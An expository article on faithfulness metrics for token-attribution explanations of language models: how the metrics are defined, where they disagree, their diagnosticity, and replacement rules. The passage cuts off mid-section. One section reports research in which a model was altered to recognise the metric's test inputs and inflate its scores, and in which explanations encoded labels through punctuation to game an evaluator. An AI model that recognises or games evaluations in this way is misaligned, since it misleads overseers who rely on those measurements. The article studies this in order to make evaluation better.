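# How robust are faithfulness metrics for explanations of language models?

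## What a faithfulness score measures and how attribution methods are ranked

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces an output, such as a sentiment label or the next word of a reply. An attribution method scores each input token by its importance to one such output. For the review "A quietly brilliant film" and the label "positive", a method might give "brilliant" a high score and "A" a score near zero. Different methods often score the same sentence differently for the same model. Researchers therefore compare them with faithfulness metrics, which are formulas that use the model's responses to score how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on.

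Most of these metrics work by removing tokens. If an explanation has identified the tokens that mattered, deleting them should change the output a lot, and deleting everything else should change it little. A typical study averages such a score over a few hundred texts or more for each of several attribution methods, then reports which method came first. A developer might use the winning method to look for spurious cues in a classifier, and a lender might use it to explain why a loan was refused. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reads the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. A ranking that changes with some minor setting of the test would be a poor guide for either use.

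### Where the importance scores come from

A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Gradient methods compute how fast the output probability changes as that vector changes. A saliency map uses this rate of change at the actual input. Integrated gradients adds up the rates along a straight line from a neutral reference input to the actual one.

Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the model's output changes. Word omission deletes one token at a time and uses the fall in probability as that token's score. LIME queries the model on many altered copies of the sentence, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses its coefficients as scores. Shapley methods average the difference a token makes over many combinations of the other tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) instead treats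 LIME and the Shapley methods as families of their own.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, builds each token's representation as a weighted mixture of the others. Attention methods use those weights as importance scores. This takes little compute, but a weight measures only how much of one token went into the mixture, and later layers may make little use of it. For that reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attention as at best a partial attribution.

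Much of the work on ranking attribution methods uses classifiers, where there is one output probability to explain. Sun notes that researchers have since adapted the methods to models that generate longer text. For these models, it is less clear what the unit of explanation should be, and the same prompt can produce different replies.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing ground truth

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier work often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that played no part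 in the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would contain no information about which tokens the model had used.

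Experiments also show that one explanation method can match human judgment better than another and still score lower on faithfulness. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which human annotators had marked the passages that support each label. On the movie reviews, attention scores matched the human markings better than LIME scores did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure that rewards ranking the marked tokens highly). But removing the tokens LIME scored highest lowered the model's confidence more than removing those attention scored highest. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three language models on about 400 examples each and found no correlation between overlap with human markings and a removal-based faithfulness score. The coefficient stayed below 0.04 in absolute value, though a sample of that size could easily miss a correlation weaker than about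 0.14.

The true explanation of a model's output is normally unknown, so explanations cannot simply be checked against it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood a model well enough to say whether an explanation of it was faithful, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, annotators cannot supply correct explanations to test against. They can mark the words they think ought to matter, but this moves the evaluation back towards plausibility. It also fails when explanations are most useful, which is when the model gives a wrong answer, because the model may have relied on something no annotator would mark.

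The true attribution can be known in toy models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear model with four inputs and the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. When every input equals 1, each weight is exactly that input's contribution to the output. In a transformer with many layers, the effect of one token depends on the others, so its contribution can't be read off in this way.

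That dependence also limits what removal can show. Jacovi and Goldberg trace removal tests to the assumption, which they do not endorse, that different parts of the input contribute independently. Another of Edin and colleagues' toy models shows how this assumption can fail. Its output is 0.7 if either of the first two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is present. When all four are present, removing any single input changes nothing because the other input in its pair remains. A test that removes one token would therefore give every possible explanation of this model a score of zero. Reviews often contain this kind of redundancy. For example, a reviewer who calls a film "brilliant" may call it "moving" in the next line.

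### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

The two most common removal metrics come from DeYoung and colleagues, who built on earlier work. Here p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label on the full input x, and R is the set of tokens that the explanation ranks highest. The label stays fixed even if the model would predict a different one for the altered input.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

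sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the important tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the important tokens are kept, so lower is better, despite the name. Either score can be negative, which means the model became more confident after the removal.

An attribution method returns a score for every token, whereas both formulas need a set, so someone has to decide how many top-ranked tokens count as important. DeYoung and colleagues first suggest the average length of the human markings in each dataset. To avoid depending on a single cut-off they also average over several, and they call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, a name taken from work on image classifiers. With d(i) for the drop in confidence at the i-th of N removal steps, it is

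AOPC = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(N)] / N

Take "A quietly brilliant film" again, and suppose a model assigns it a 0.90 probability of being positive. An attribution method ranks the tokens in the order "brilliant", "quietly", "film", "A". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Top tokens | Text after removing them | Probability | Drop | Text when only they remain | Probability | Drop |
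|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quietly film | 0.60 | 0.30 | brilliant | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | A film | 0.55 | 0.35 | quietly brilliant | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 3 | A | 0.50 | 0.40 | quietly brilliant film | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.40 | A quietly brilliant film | 0.90 | 0.00 |

If only the top token counts as important, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good because the model loses much of its confidence without "brilliant" and keeps nearly all of it with that word alone. Averaging the four drops from removal gives an AOPC comprehensiveness of (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4, or about 0.36.

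Edin and colleagues compute the averaged form of sufficiency by removing tokens in reverse order, starting with the lowest-ranked. Removing "A", then "film", then "quietly", then "brilliant" produces drops of 0.00, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40, which average about 0.12. Most of that average comes from the last step, which leaves an empty text and so produces a drop of 0.40 under any ranking.

Now suppose a second method ranks "film" first and keeps the other tokens in the same order. Removing "film" leaves "A quietly brilliant", on which the model is still 0.88 confident, so comprehensiveness at one token is only 0.02. The next removal leaves "A quietly". If the model's confidence there is 0.54, and the remaining two steps are the same as before, the second method's AOPC is about 0.30. The first method scores higher on both measures, but its lead falls from 0.28 at one token to about 0.07 on the average.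 The order holds in a case this lopsided, but it might not for two methods of similar quality.

Authors also differ in which remov
steps they average over. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens, while Edin and colleagues average over every removal step. Four of the five percentages fall within the top fifth of tokens, so they give most of the weight to the highest-ranked tokens, whereas averaging over every step weights the top and bottom halves of the ordering equally. The percentages also work poorly for short texts. One of the ERASER datasets has inputs of about 16 tokens, and 5 percent of 16 is less than one token.

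A smaller discrepancy between papers is how they average scores. The ERASER formula includes a step at which nothing has been removed and divides by six, whereas *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses the same five percentages and divides by five. Since the extra step adds nothing to comprehensiveness, the ERASER score is five sixths of the other. This cannot change the ranking of methods within a study, but it makes raw scores incomparable between studies that use different formulas.

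These metrics remain in regular use. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as widely adopted. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports both for six models, along with a normalised form of AOPC.

### From scores to a ranking

To rank attribution methods, a researcher runs each one on every text in a test set, scores each explanation with the chosen metric, and sorts the methods by their average scores. The ERASER results for movie reviews are an example. The model was a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The "random" row gives the result of assigning importance scores at random, averaged over ten runs.

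| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME comes first in both columns and random scores come last. Gradient and attention rank between them, with gradient ahead on comprehensiveness and attention ahead on sufficiency. The gaps are small (0.013 and 0.015) and might be due to chance on a single dataset, but in the results that DeYoung and colleagues report, gradient has the better comprehensiveness on all seven datasets and attention has the better sufficiency on five. Which of the two appears more faithful therefore depends largely on the metric.

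A comparison of this kind involves five choices: the metric, the replacement rule, the number of tokens to remove, the dataset and the model. The replacement rule determines what happens to a removed token. DeYoung and colleagues delete it, while Edin and colleagues replace it with a mask token, or with the end-of-text token in GPT-2, which has no mask token. The example above showed how much the number of tokens removed can change the gap between two methods. In ERASER, the choice of model depends partly on the dataset, because two of the datasets have texts too long for the BERT classifier and the researchers used an older kind of model for them.

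The choices can also favour one attribution method by construction. Word omission gives the top rank to the token whose deletion lowers the probability most. Comprehensiveness measures the same drop when it is computed by deleting only the top-ranked token. Under those settings, no other method can beat word omission on any sentence, so its win is little evidence of how well it would do on any other test.

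To say how far two rankings agree, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of methods and asks whether both rankings place the two in the same order. With C for the number of pairs ordered alike and D for the number ordered oppositely, and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. A value near 0 means that about as many pairs conflict as agree.

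Chan and colleagues applied four attribution methods to a small convolutional sentiment classifier's prediction for one sentence, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They then ranked the four explanations by two metrics, sufficiency averaged over the five ERASER percentages and a decision-flip metric. The decision-flip metric removes tokens in order of importance and records the smallest fraction that must be removed to change the predicted label. An explanation with a smaller fraction counts as more faithful.

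| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by decision flip |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

The four methods form six pairs. Integrated gradients ranks above the saliency map in both columns, so that pair agrees. The other five pairs all reverse because each includes LIME or word omission, which swap first and last place. Tau is therefore (1 − 5) / 6, or about −0.67, so the rankings are close to opposite even though two of the four methods keep the same rank in both columns.

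One possible reason is that the two metrics measure different things. Removing a few words may be enough to flip the label even though those words, standing alone, would not support it. An explanation that picks them out would do well on the decision-flip metric and badly on sufficiency. However, this example covers only one sentence and one model, and averaging over a dataset could remove much of the conflict. For the three methods in the ERASER table, excluding the random scores, the two metrics agree on the order of two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 0.33. Tau is also a coarse measure here, because three methods allow only four possible values and swapping two adjacent methods changes it by two thirds.

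A high tau would not show that either ranking is right, because it compares the rankings only with each other, not with what the model relied on. Sorting the methods alphabetically, for example, would give the same ranking for every metric, dataset and model. A more realistic problem is that removal metrics all feed the model damaged sentences, which are out-of-distribution inputs (unlike those it was trained on), so two metrics could agree because both are affected by the same damage. Chan and colleagues try to assess correctness indirectly through diagnosticity, roughly how often a metric scores a real explanation above random importance scores, but this relies on an assumption about which explanation is more faithful.

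Shanklin and colleagues note that a metric's reliability does not establish that it measures the right thing. They prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the general idea of faithfulness allows for both. On that view, a reversal between two metrics need not mean that either is faulty, since each may test a different claim about the model. That explanation is harder to apply when changing only the replacement token reverses the ranking under a single metric, because the researcher usually means to test the same claim both times.

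## Choosing a metric and checking that it can tell good explanations from bad

The metric determines what "more faithful" means for every method in a comparison. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only an explanation's ranking of the tokens and the model's confidence after tokens are removed. Some alternatives use less information, and others use the importance scores themselves.

### What the other metrics test

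Decision-flip metrics use only the predicted label. One version records the fraction of tokens needed to change the label. A simpler version deletes the top-ranked token and scores the explanation 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. For "A quietly brilliant film", comprehensiveness clearly separates an explanation that ranks "brilliant" first from one that ranks "film" first. The single-token flip metric scores both 0, because the model still labels the review positive after either deletion. Chan and colleagues add that flips depend on the model's default label. If a model also labels an empty text positive, deleting words from a positive review may never change the label, however good the explanation is.

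Correlation metrics use the sizes of the importance scores. In the version that Chan and colleagues tested, the researcher deletes each token on its own, records the model's confidence each time, correlates the importance scores with those confidences, and reverses the sign of the result. A high value means that deleting higher-scored tokens leaves the model less confident. To measure monotonicity, the researcher starts from an empty text, restores the tokens from least to most important, and correlates each token's score with the model's confidence after restoring it. Some authors use the same name for a stricter yes-or-no test, which an explanation fails if the confidence falls at any step.

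Infidelity treats the importance scores as numerical predictions. The researcher alters the input at random many times. For each alteration, the scores imply a predicted change in the output, which is the sum of each feature's score multiplied by the amount by which that feature changed. Then

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Lower infidelity is better, and zero means that all the explanation's predictions were right. Multiplying all of an explanation's scores by ten does not change its comprehensiveness or sufficiency, because the tokens stay in the same order, but it can make its infidelity much worse. Faithfulness correlation, a related metric, removes random sets of tokens and correlates the drops in the model's output with the summed scores of the removed tokens, so the scale of the scores does not affect it.

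### Why two metrics can reverse an order

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank some pair of explanations of the same output in strictly opposite orders. Such metrics can still agree most of the time.

They construct one example that covers infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The values below are theirs divided by 20, which turns them into probabilities and leaves the rankings unchanged. A model takes four features and gives its label a probability of 1.00 when all four are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 on its own lowers the probability to 0.40, 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95 respectively. With only two features left, the probability is 0.05 for features 1 and 2, 0.35 for 2 and 3, 0.30 for 3 and 4, and 0.25 for 1 and 4. The example compares three explanations, and the two highest-scored features in each are treated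 as the important ones.

| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

For explanation B, keeping only features 2 and 3 gives a probability of 0.35, so sufficiency is 0.65. Removing them, which leaves features 1 and 4, gives a probability of 0.25, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. Infidelity is computed here by altering one feature at a time, and explanation A matches all four resulting drops exactly.

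Each explanation scores best on one metric. The metrics disagree because of how the features combine, even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output. Removing feature 3 lowers the output by 0.10 and removing feature 4 lowers it by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.95. The single-feature drops don't reflect this joint effect, so an explanation can match them perfectly and still miss the pair of features whose removal lowers the output most.

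To locate such differences, Shanklin and colleagues break a metric into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the researcher runs the model. The assessment is the rule for what counts as a good response to each one. The aggregation turns the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight metrics in this form, which they call the faithfulness functional, and show that the rewritten versions rank every pair of explanations exactly as the originals do. Five of the eight are:

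| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Top-ranked tokens removed | Drop in confidence, larger is better | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top-ranked tokens removed at several cut-offs | Drop in confidence, larger is better | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only top-ranked tokens kept | Drop in confidence, smaller is better | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Random alterations | Squared gap between predicted and actual change, smaller is better | Mean |
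| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Actual drop paired with the summed scores | Correlation |

A small difference in one component of a metric can change how it scores an explanation. Prediction gap on important features perturbs the top-ranked features, much as AOPC does, but measures the size of the change in the model's prediction regardless of direction. If perturbing those features makes the model more confident, the explanation's AOPC score falls but its prediction gap score rises.

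### Incomplete specification or measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation should describe the model accurately, but a list of highlighted words doesn't specify which claim it makes about the model. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words would be enough to support the prediction. In the constructed case, C is the best explanation under one reading and B under the other. On this view, settling the disagreement requires deciding what the explanation will be used to claim, which a more precise metric cannot do.

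The rival view is that the metrics all measure a single quantity imperfectly, and that they disagree because of measurement error. Researchers who hold this view would look for the metric with the smallest error, or check whether several metrics converge. Shanklin and colleagues reply that their reconstructions recover each metric exactly, so the metrics must differ in what they define, not in how well they compute it. But exact reconstruction does not rule out measurement error, since one can also write down exactly what a badly calibrated thermometer reports. Their argument from ambiguity is stronger because it does not depend on the reconstructions, and it explains the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness without treating either as defective.

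Each view can also be right about different choices. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some settings, such as the reference value that replaces a removed feature, could count as part of the claim in one application and as a source of error in another.

Their example of a loan refusal shows why the choice of claim matters. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score when they occur together, but nothing when either occurs alone. Past delinquency alone adds 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2 points, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the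 notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

A metric based on changing one factor at a time would favour a different notice, but it fails when factors are redundant, as in the earlier toy model. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, the metric assigns no importance to either. Lenders could therefore reasonably choose different metrics depending on whether they want applicants to find errors or want to divide up responsibility for the score. The example uses a few credit variables, but the same joint effects occur among words.

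### How often metrics agree in practice

A constructed case shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) measured how well metrics agree on document tasks, which included classifying scanned pages, labelling the entries on forms and receipts, and answering questions about a document. They ran 13 attribution methods on eight datasets and four models, ranked the methods by each metric, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and two related metrics agreed strongly with one another. Another metric, sensitivity-n, agreed moderately with these, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65.

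Infidelity and the yes-or-no version of monotonicity did not agree with any other metric. Monotonicity was zero most of the time because a little noise was enough to fail an explanation, and infidelity was nearly the same for every method except the two based on attention. With so little spread in the scores, the order of the methods was close to arbitrary, so the disagreement should not be read as a competing ranking.

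These results apply only partly to language models. Two of the four models, BERT and RoBERTa, take only text as input. The other two also use the page layout, and one of them uses the page image as well. All four classify text or label spans of it, and none generates replies. The reported correlations combine results from all the models, although Saifullah and colleagues found much the same pattern in each task.

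The strong agreement probably overstates how well the metrics would agree when comparing methods of similar quality, for two reasons. First, nearly all the metrics used the same grouping of tokens into words and the same replacement values, so any distortion from those settings would affect them alike. Second, the 13 methods included some weak ones. Several simple gradient methods ranked near the bottom on most metrics, and agreement on those low ranks raises the overall correlation. If two metrics ranked the top four methods in opposite orders and agreed on the other nine, their Spearman correlation would still be about 0.95.

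Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found weaker agreement, on very different data. They used 13 tables of measurements, such as the chemical properties of wines, and models such as random forests. Their own metric adds up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature and checks how closely the total matches the model's output on unseen data. They correlated this metric with five existing ones but did not report how those five agree with each other.

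When the researchers ranked four explanation methods within a single dataset, model and data split, their metric had an average correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity. Pooling all the cases changed these figures to 0.63 and 0.12. The within-case figures are more useful to someone choosing a method, because that person has one model and one dataset. The study included no language models, and two of the four methods draw curves for numerical features and have no obvious counterpart for words, so the results give little idea of how closely the metrics would agree on text. They do show that pooled correlations can be a poor guide to agreement in an individual case.

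### Diagnosticity

Agreement cannot show which metric is right, so Chan and colleagues tried to measure how well each one recognises a faithful explanation. They define the diagnosticity of a metric as the probability that it puts two explanations, u and v, in the right order:

diagnosticity = P(the metric scores u as more faithful | u is more faithful than v)

Estimating diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is known. Nobody can be certain which one that is, so Chan and colleagues use pairs in which u is very likely to be more faithful. They prove that if the chance of being wrong about a pair is below some small number ε, the estimate differs from the true diagnosticity by less than ε.

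To make each pair, they draw a text at random from a test set. They produce u by explaining the model's prediction with one of six method variants, also drawn at random: LIME, word omission, two forms of saliency map and two forms of integrated gradients. They produce v by giving each token a random number between 0 and 1. They make 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier, using three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news articles) and two classifiers (BERT and a small convolutional network). The table gives each metric's average diagnosticity over the three datasets and the average number of times it has to run the model on an altered text.

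| Metric | BERT (%) | Convolutional network (%) | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Correlation | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Decision flip, single token | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do as well as any other metric and take far less computation than monotonicity. But comprehensiveness failed to score the real explanation above the random one in almost a quarter of the pairs for BERT. That error rate is for single texts. Averaging over many texts, as a comparison of methods does, would separate most real methods from random scores much more reliably.

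Single-token decision flip identified the better explanation over random scores in only 8.1 percent of cases, mostly because of ties. Deleting one token seldom changes the label, so both explanations usually score zero, and a tie counts as a failure. On most texts, the metric is therefore uninformative rather than misleading, because it ranks neither explanation higher.

The order of the leading metrics is less certain than their averages suggest. Monotonicity beat comprehensiveness for BERT on one of the film-review datasets (75.9 to 75.4) and for the convolutional network on the other (77.1 to 73.5). The smaller of these datasets has only 1,821 test texts, so 8,000 pairs must reuse many texts and carry less information than 8,000 separate texts would. Chan and colleagues never measure ε. If one real explanation in ten were no better than random scores, their bound would allow an error of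 up to ten points, which is larger than the gap between the top three metrics.

### What beating random scores leaves open

Someone choosing between LIME and integrated gradients needs a metric that can order two reasonable explanations. Diagnosticity, as Chan and colleagues estimate it, tests the easier task of telling an explanation from random scores. Suppose that the true faithfulness is 0.10 for random scores, 0.60 for method A and 0.65 for method B on every text. Suppose also that a metric reports these values correctly except that it adds 0.10 to A, because A works in much the same way as the metric. The metric's diagnosticity is perfect because it scores both methods well above random. But it also wrongly ranks A above B on every text, and collecting more texts will not correct this.

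Metrics with good diagnosticity can still disagree about real explanation methods. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the two highest average diagnosticity scores in Chan and colleagues' table, for both models, yet they rank gradient and attention scores in opposite orders on five of the seven ERASER datasets. If there is one correct order, one of the metrics is wrong on each of those five datasets. If the metrics instead test different claims, users cannot use diagnosticity to decide which claim they should care about.

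The check also can't support a later finding that a method is better than random. Chan and colleagues build the pairs on the assumption that the real methods are usually better, and choose metrics by how well their results fit that assumption. If a method were no better than random, a sound metric would look worse.

### Pairs with a known order

An explanation is harder to tell apart from a copy degraded by a controlled amount than from random scores. Selbæk and Hammer added noise to the effect curves derived from each explanation, at 0.5, 1 and 2 times the curve's variation. Finally, they shuffled each curve, so that the same effects appeared at the wrong feature values. They then measured the fraction of pairs in which each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one (chance is 0.5).

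Faithfulness correlation succeeded in 94 percent of cases at the lowest noise level and in more than 99 percent after shuffling. Infidelity's success rate rose from 76 percent at the lowest noise level to 96 percent at the highest, but it was only 35 percent after shuffling, so infidelity scored the shuffled explanation above the intact one more often than not. A comparison with random noise alone would have missed this fault. Selbæk and Hammer think it occurs because infidelity largely tests the sizes of the effects, which shuffling preserves.

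Some of the metrics in Selbæk and Hammer's test use attributions derived from the curves that the researchers damaged, and they acknowledge that damaging the attributions directly might rank the metrics differently. Their results come from tabular data, but the procedure would also work on text. Researchers could swap some of the token scores in a real explanation of a review and check whether the metric's score changes. This would test whether a metric is sensitive to small errors within one method, but not whether it can rank two different methods fairly.

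Planting a shortcut in the training data can show which tokens a model relies on without using an attribution method. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial tokens into training texts so that the tokens determined the label. After training, they verified that the model relied on these tokens, then checked whether each attribution method ranked them at the top. Some popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a simple gradient method did well for BERT.

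The same set-up can test a metric. Suppose an artificial word in a review decides the label, whatever else the review contains. One explanation ranks that word first, and another ranks "brilliant" first. A metric for what the prediction depends on should score the first explanation higher. If it doesn't, the metric or its settings are wrong. A researcher could also plant a range of cues, including pairs of words that matter only together or only in a certain order, to find out which kinds of dependence the metric misses. If two real attribution methods differ in how highly they rank the cue, their explanations would supply the kind of pair that diagnosticity lacks.

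Planting a shortcut shows which tokens an explanation should rank highest only if the model really uses the shortcut. Researchers can check this by swapping the planted token for one that signals the other label and seeing whether the prediction changes to match. Both versions resemble the training texts, so the swap avoids the distortion that deletion causes. Even then, the test establishes only which tokens matter most, not how to rank the rest. It also requires training a new model, whose reliance on one decisive word may differ from the way an ordinary model combines weak evidence from a whole review. Failing the test therefore reveals a serious problem with a metric, but a metric that passes may still fail on ordinary text.

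Metrics can also be tested on models simple enough to read directly, where the correct explanation is known. Chan and colleagues suggest linear models for future work, since their weights give the correct explanation. Selbæk and Hammer cite earlier research in which several widely used metrics failed to recover the correct scores even on transparent models. Written explanations have no token scores to compare, so a variant called causal diagnosticity creates the pairs by editing the model.

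### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

The checks so far keep the model fixed. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) changed the model. They raised its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

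Their method relies on texts with their top-ranked words missing being easy to tell from ordinary ones. They trained a second BERT model, the case detector, to distinguish three kinds of input: an ordinary text, the explanation's tokens alone, and a text without those tokens. For the two altered kinds, it also had to identify which label the explanation was for, which makes five cases when there are two labels. They then placed the detector in front of the original classifier, which still classifies ordinary texts as before. The combined model outputs a confidence of 1 in the explained label when the input contains only the explanation's tokens, and 0 when those tokens are missing, which maximises the two metrics.

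Hsia and colleagues took the top 10 percent of tokens as the explanation and trained a separate detector for each attribution method. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. Comprehensiveness changed as follows on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

| Method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
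| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The average gain was 0.59 on film reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ. Sufficiency improved less, by 0.05 and 0.20, partly because the original model was already confident when given only the explanation (86 percent on average for film reviews). Random explanations of the modified model scored higher than any real method's explanations of the original model. The published scores for random explanations are identical on the two datasets, on both metrics, so one set may have been copied by mistake. The other rows show the same effect.

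On film reviews, the modification also reversed the ranking of the three real methods, moving attention from last to first and LIME from first to last. Hsia and colleagues explain that the scores fall short of the maximum mainly because the detector sometimes misidentifies its input. The new ranking therefore probably reflects how easy each method's explanations were to detect, and is weak evidence of which words the classifier used on ordinary reviews.

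The metric correctly reflects the modified model's behaviour on altered texts, where it loses all confidence when those words are missing. But people want explanations of what a model does with ordinary texts, and on those the two models behave the same. The experiment shows that behaviour on ordinary texts places almost no limit on the score. A high score is therefore weak evidence that one model is easier to explain than another. It is also a poor target for training, since a model could learn to recognise the test.

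Bad explanations can still score well when the model used for testing has seen incomplete texts in training. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, a set of metrics that trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the label from the explanation alone. An explanation can pass this test by encoding the label, for instance by highlighting a full stop in every positive text and a comma in every negative one. They found that simple codes of this kind achieved the best possible scores.

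The experiment has narrower implications for someone comparing attribution methods on one unmodified classifier. All the methods are tested on the same model, which nobody has trained to detect the test, so the experiment does not show that their ranking is wrong. It also does not estimate how often ordinary training produces a similar effect by accident. The ranking could still be wrong, because ordinary training does not teach a classifier how to respond to missing words. If one method tends to remove whole phrases and another removes scattered words, the model may react to the different kinds of damage as well as to the lost information. Its reaction also depends on what the researcher puts in the gaps.

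## Choosing what replaces a removed token

A researcher can remove "brilliant" from "A quietly brilliant film" by deleting it and closing the gap, replacing it with a special token or another word, or keeping the text intact and stopping the rest of the model from using that position. Each method gives the model a different input, and most change something besides the missing word, but published comparisons treat them all as removal.

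### The replacement rules

The replacement options depend partly on the type of model. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once. They learned by predicting words hidden behind a mask token. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, learned to predict each token from the ones before it, so they didn't need a mask token in training.

| Rule | What the model receives | What else changes | Where it works |
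|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "A quietly film" | The text gets shorter and later tokens change position | Any model |
| Mask token | A mask token between "quietly" and "film" | An encoder may infer the hidden word | Models with a mask token, such as BERT |
| Unknown token | A token that stands for an unrecognised word | The text appears to contain a very rare word | Models with an unknown token |
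| Padding, end-of-text token or spaces | A token that normally fills out or separates texts | The text may look interrupted | Most models |
| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros at that position | The position still takes a share of attention | Models whose embeddings the researcher can edit |
| Blocked attention | The full text, with one position that no other can read | Attention to the other tokens increases | Transformers whose attention the researcher can edit |
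| Words from other examples | "A quietly table film" | The new word brings its own meaning | Any model |
| Edit by a second model | "A quietly dull film" | The text may now support another label | Any model, given a suitable editor |

Deletion is the simplest rule and works even on a commercial model that returns only its outputs. It has side effects because transformers use token positions. Deleting a token shifts every later one and makes the words on either side of the gap adjacent. In an example sentence from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022), the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" rose from 0.07 to 0.12 when "is" was deleted, but only to 0.08 when "is" was replaced with the unknown token.

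Deletion can also change the remaining tokens. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, avoid deletion partly because the tokeniser has to process the shortened text again and may split it differently. Many tokens are only pieces of words, so deleting one can leave a different word. If a tokeniser splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", deleting "un" reverses the meaning.

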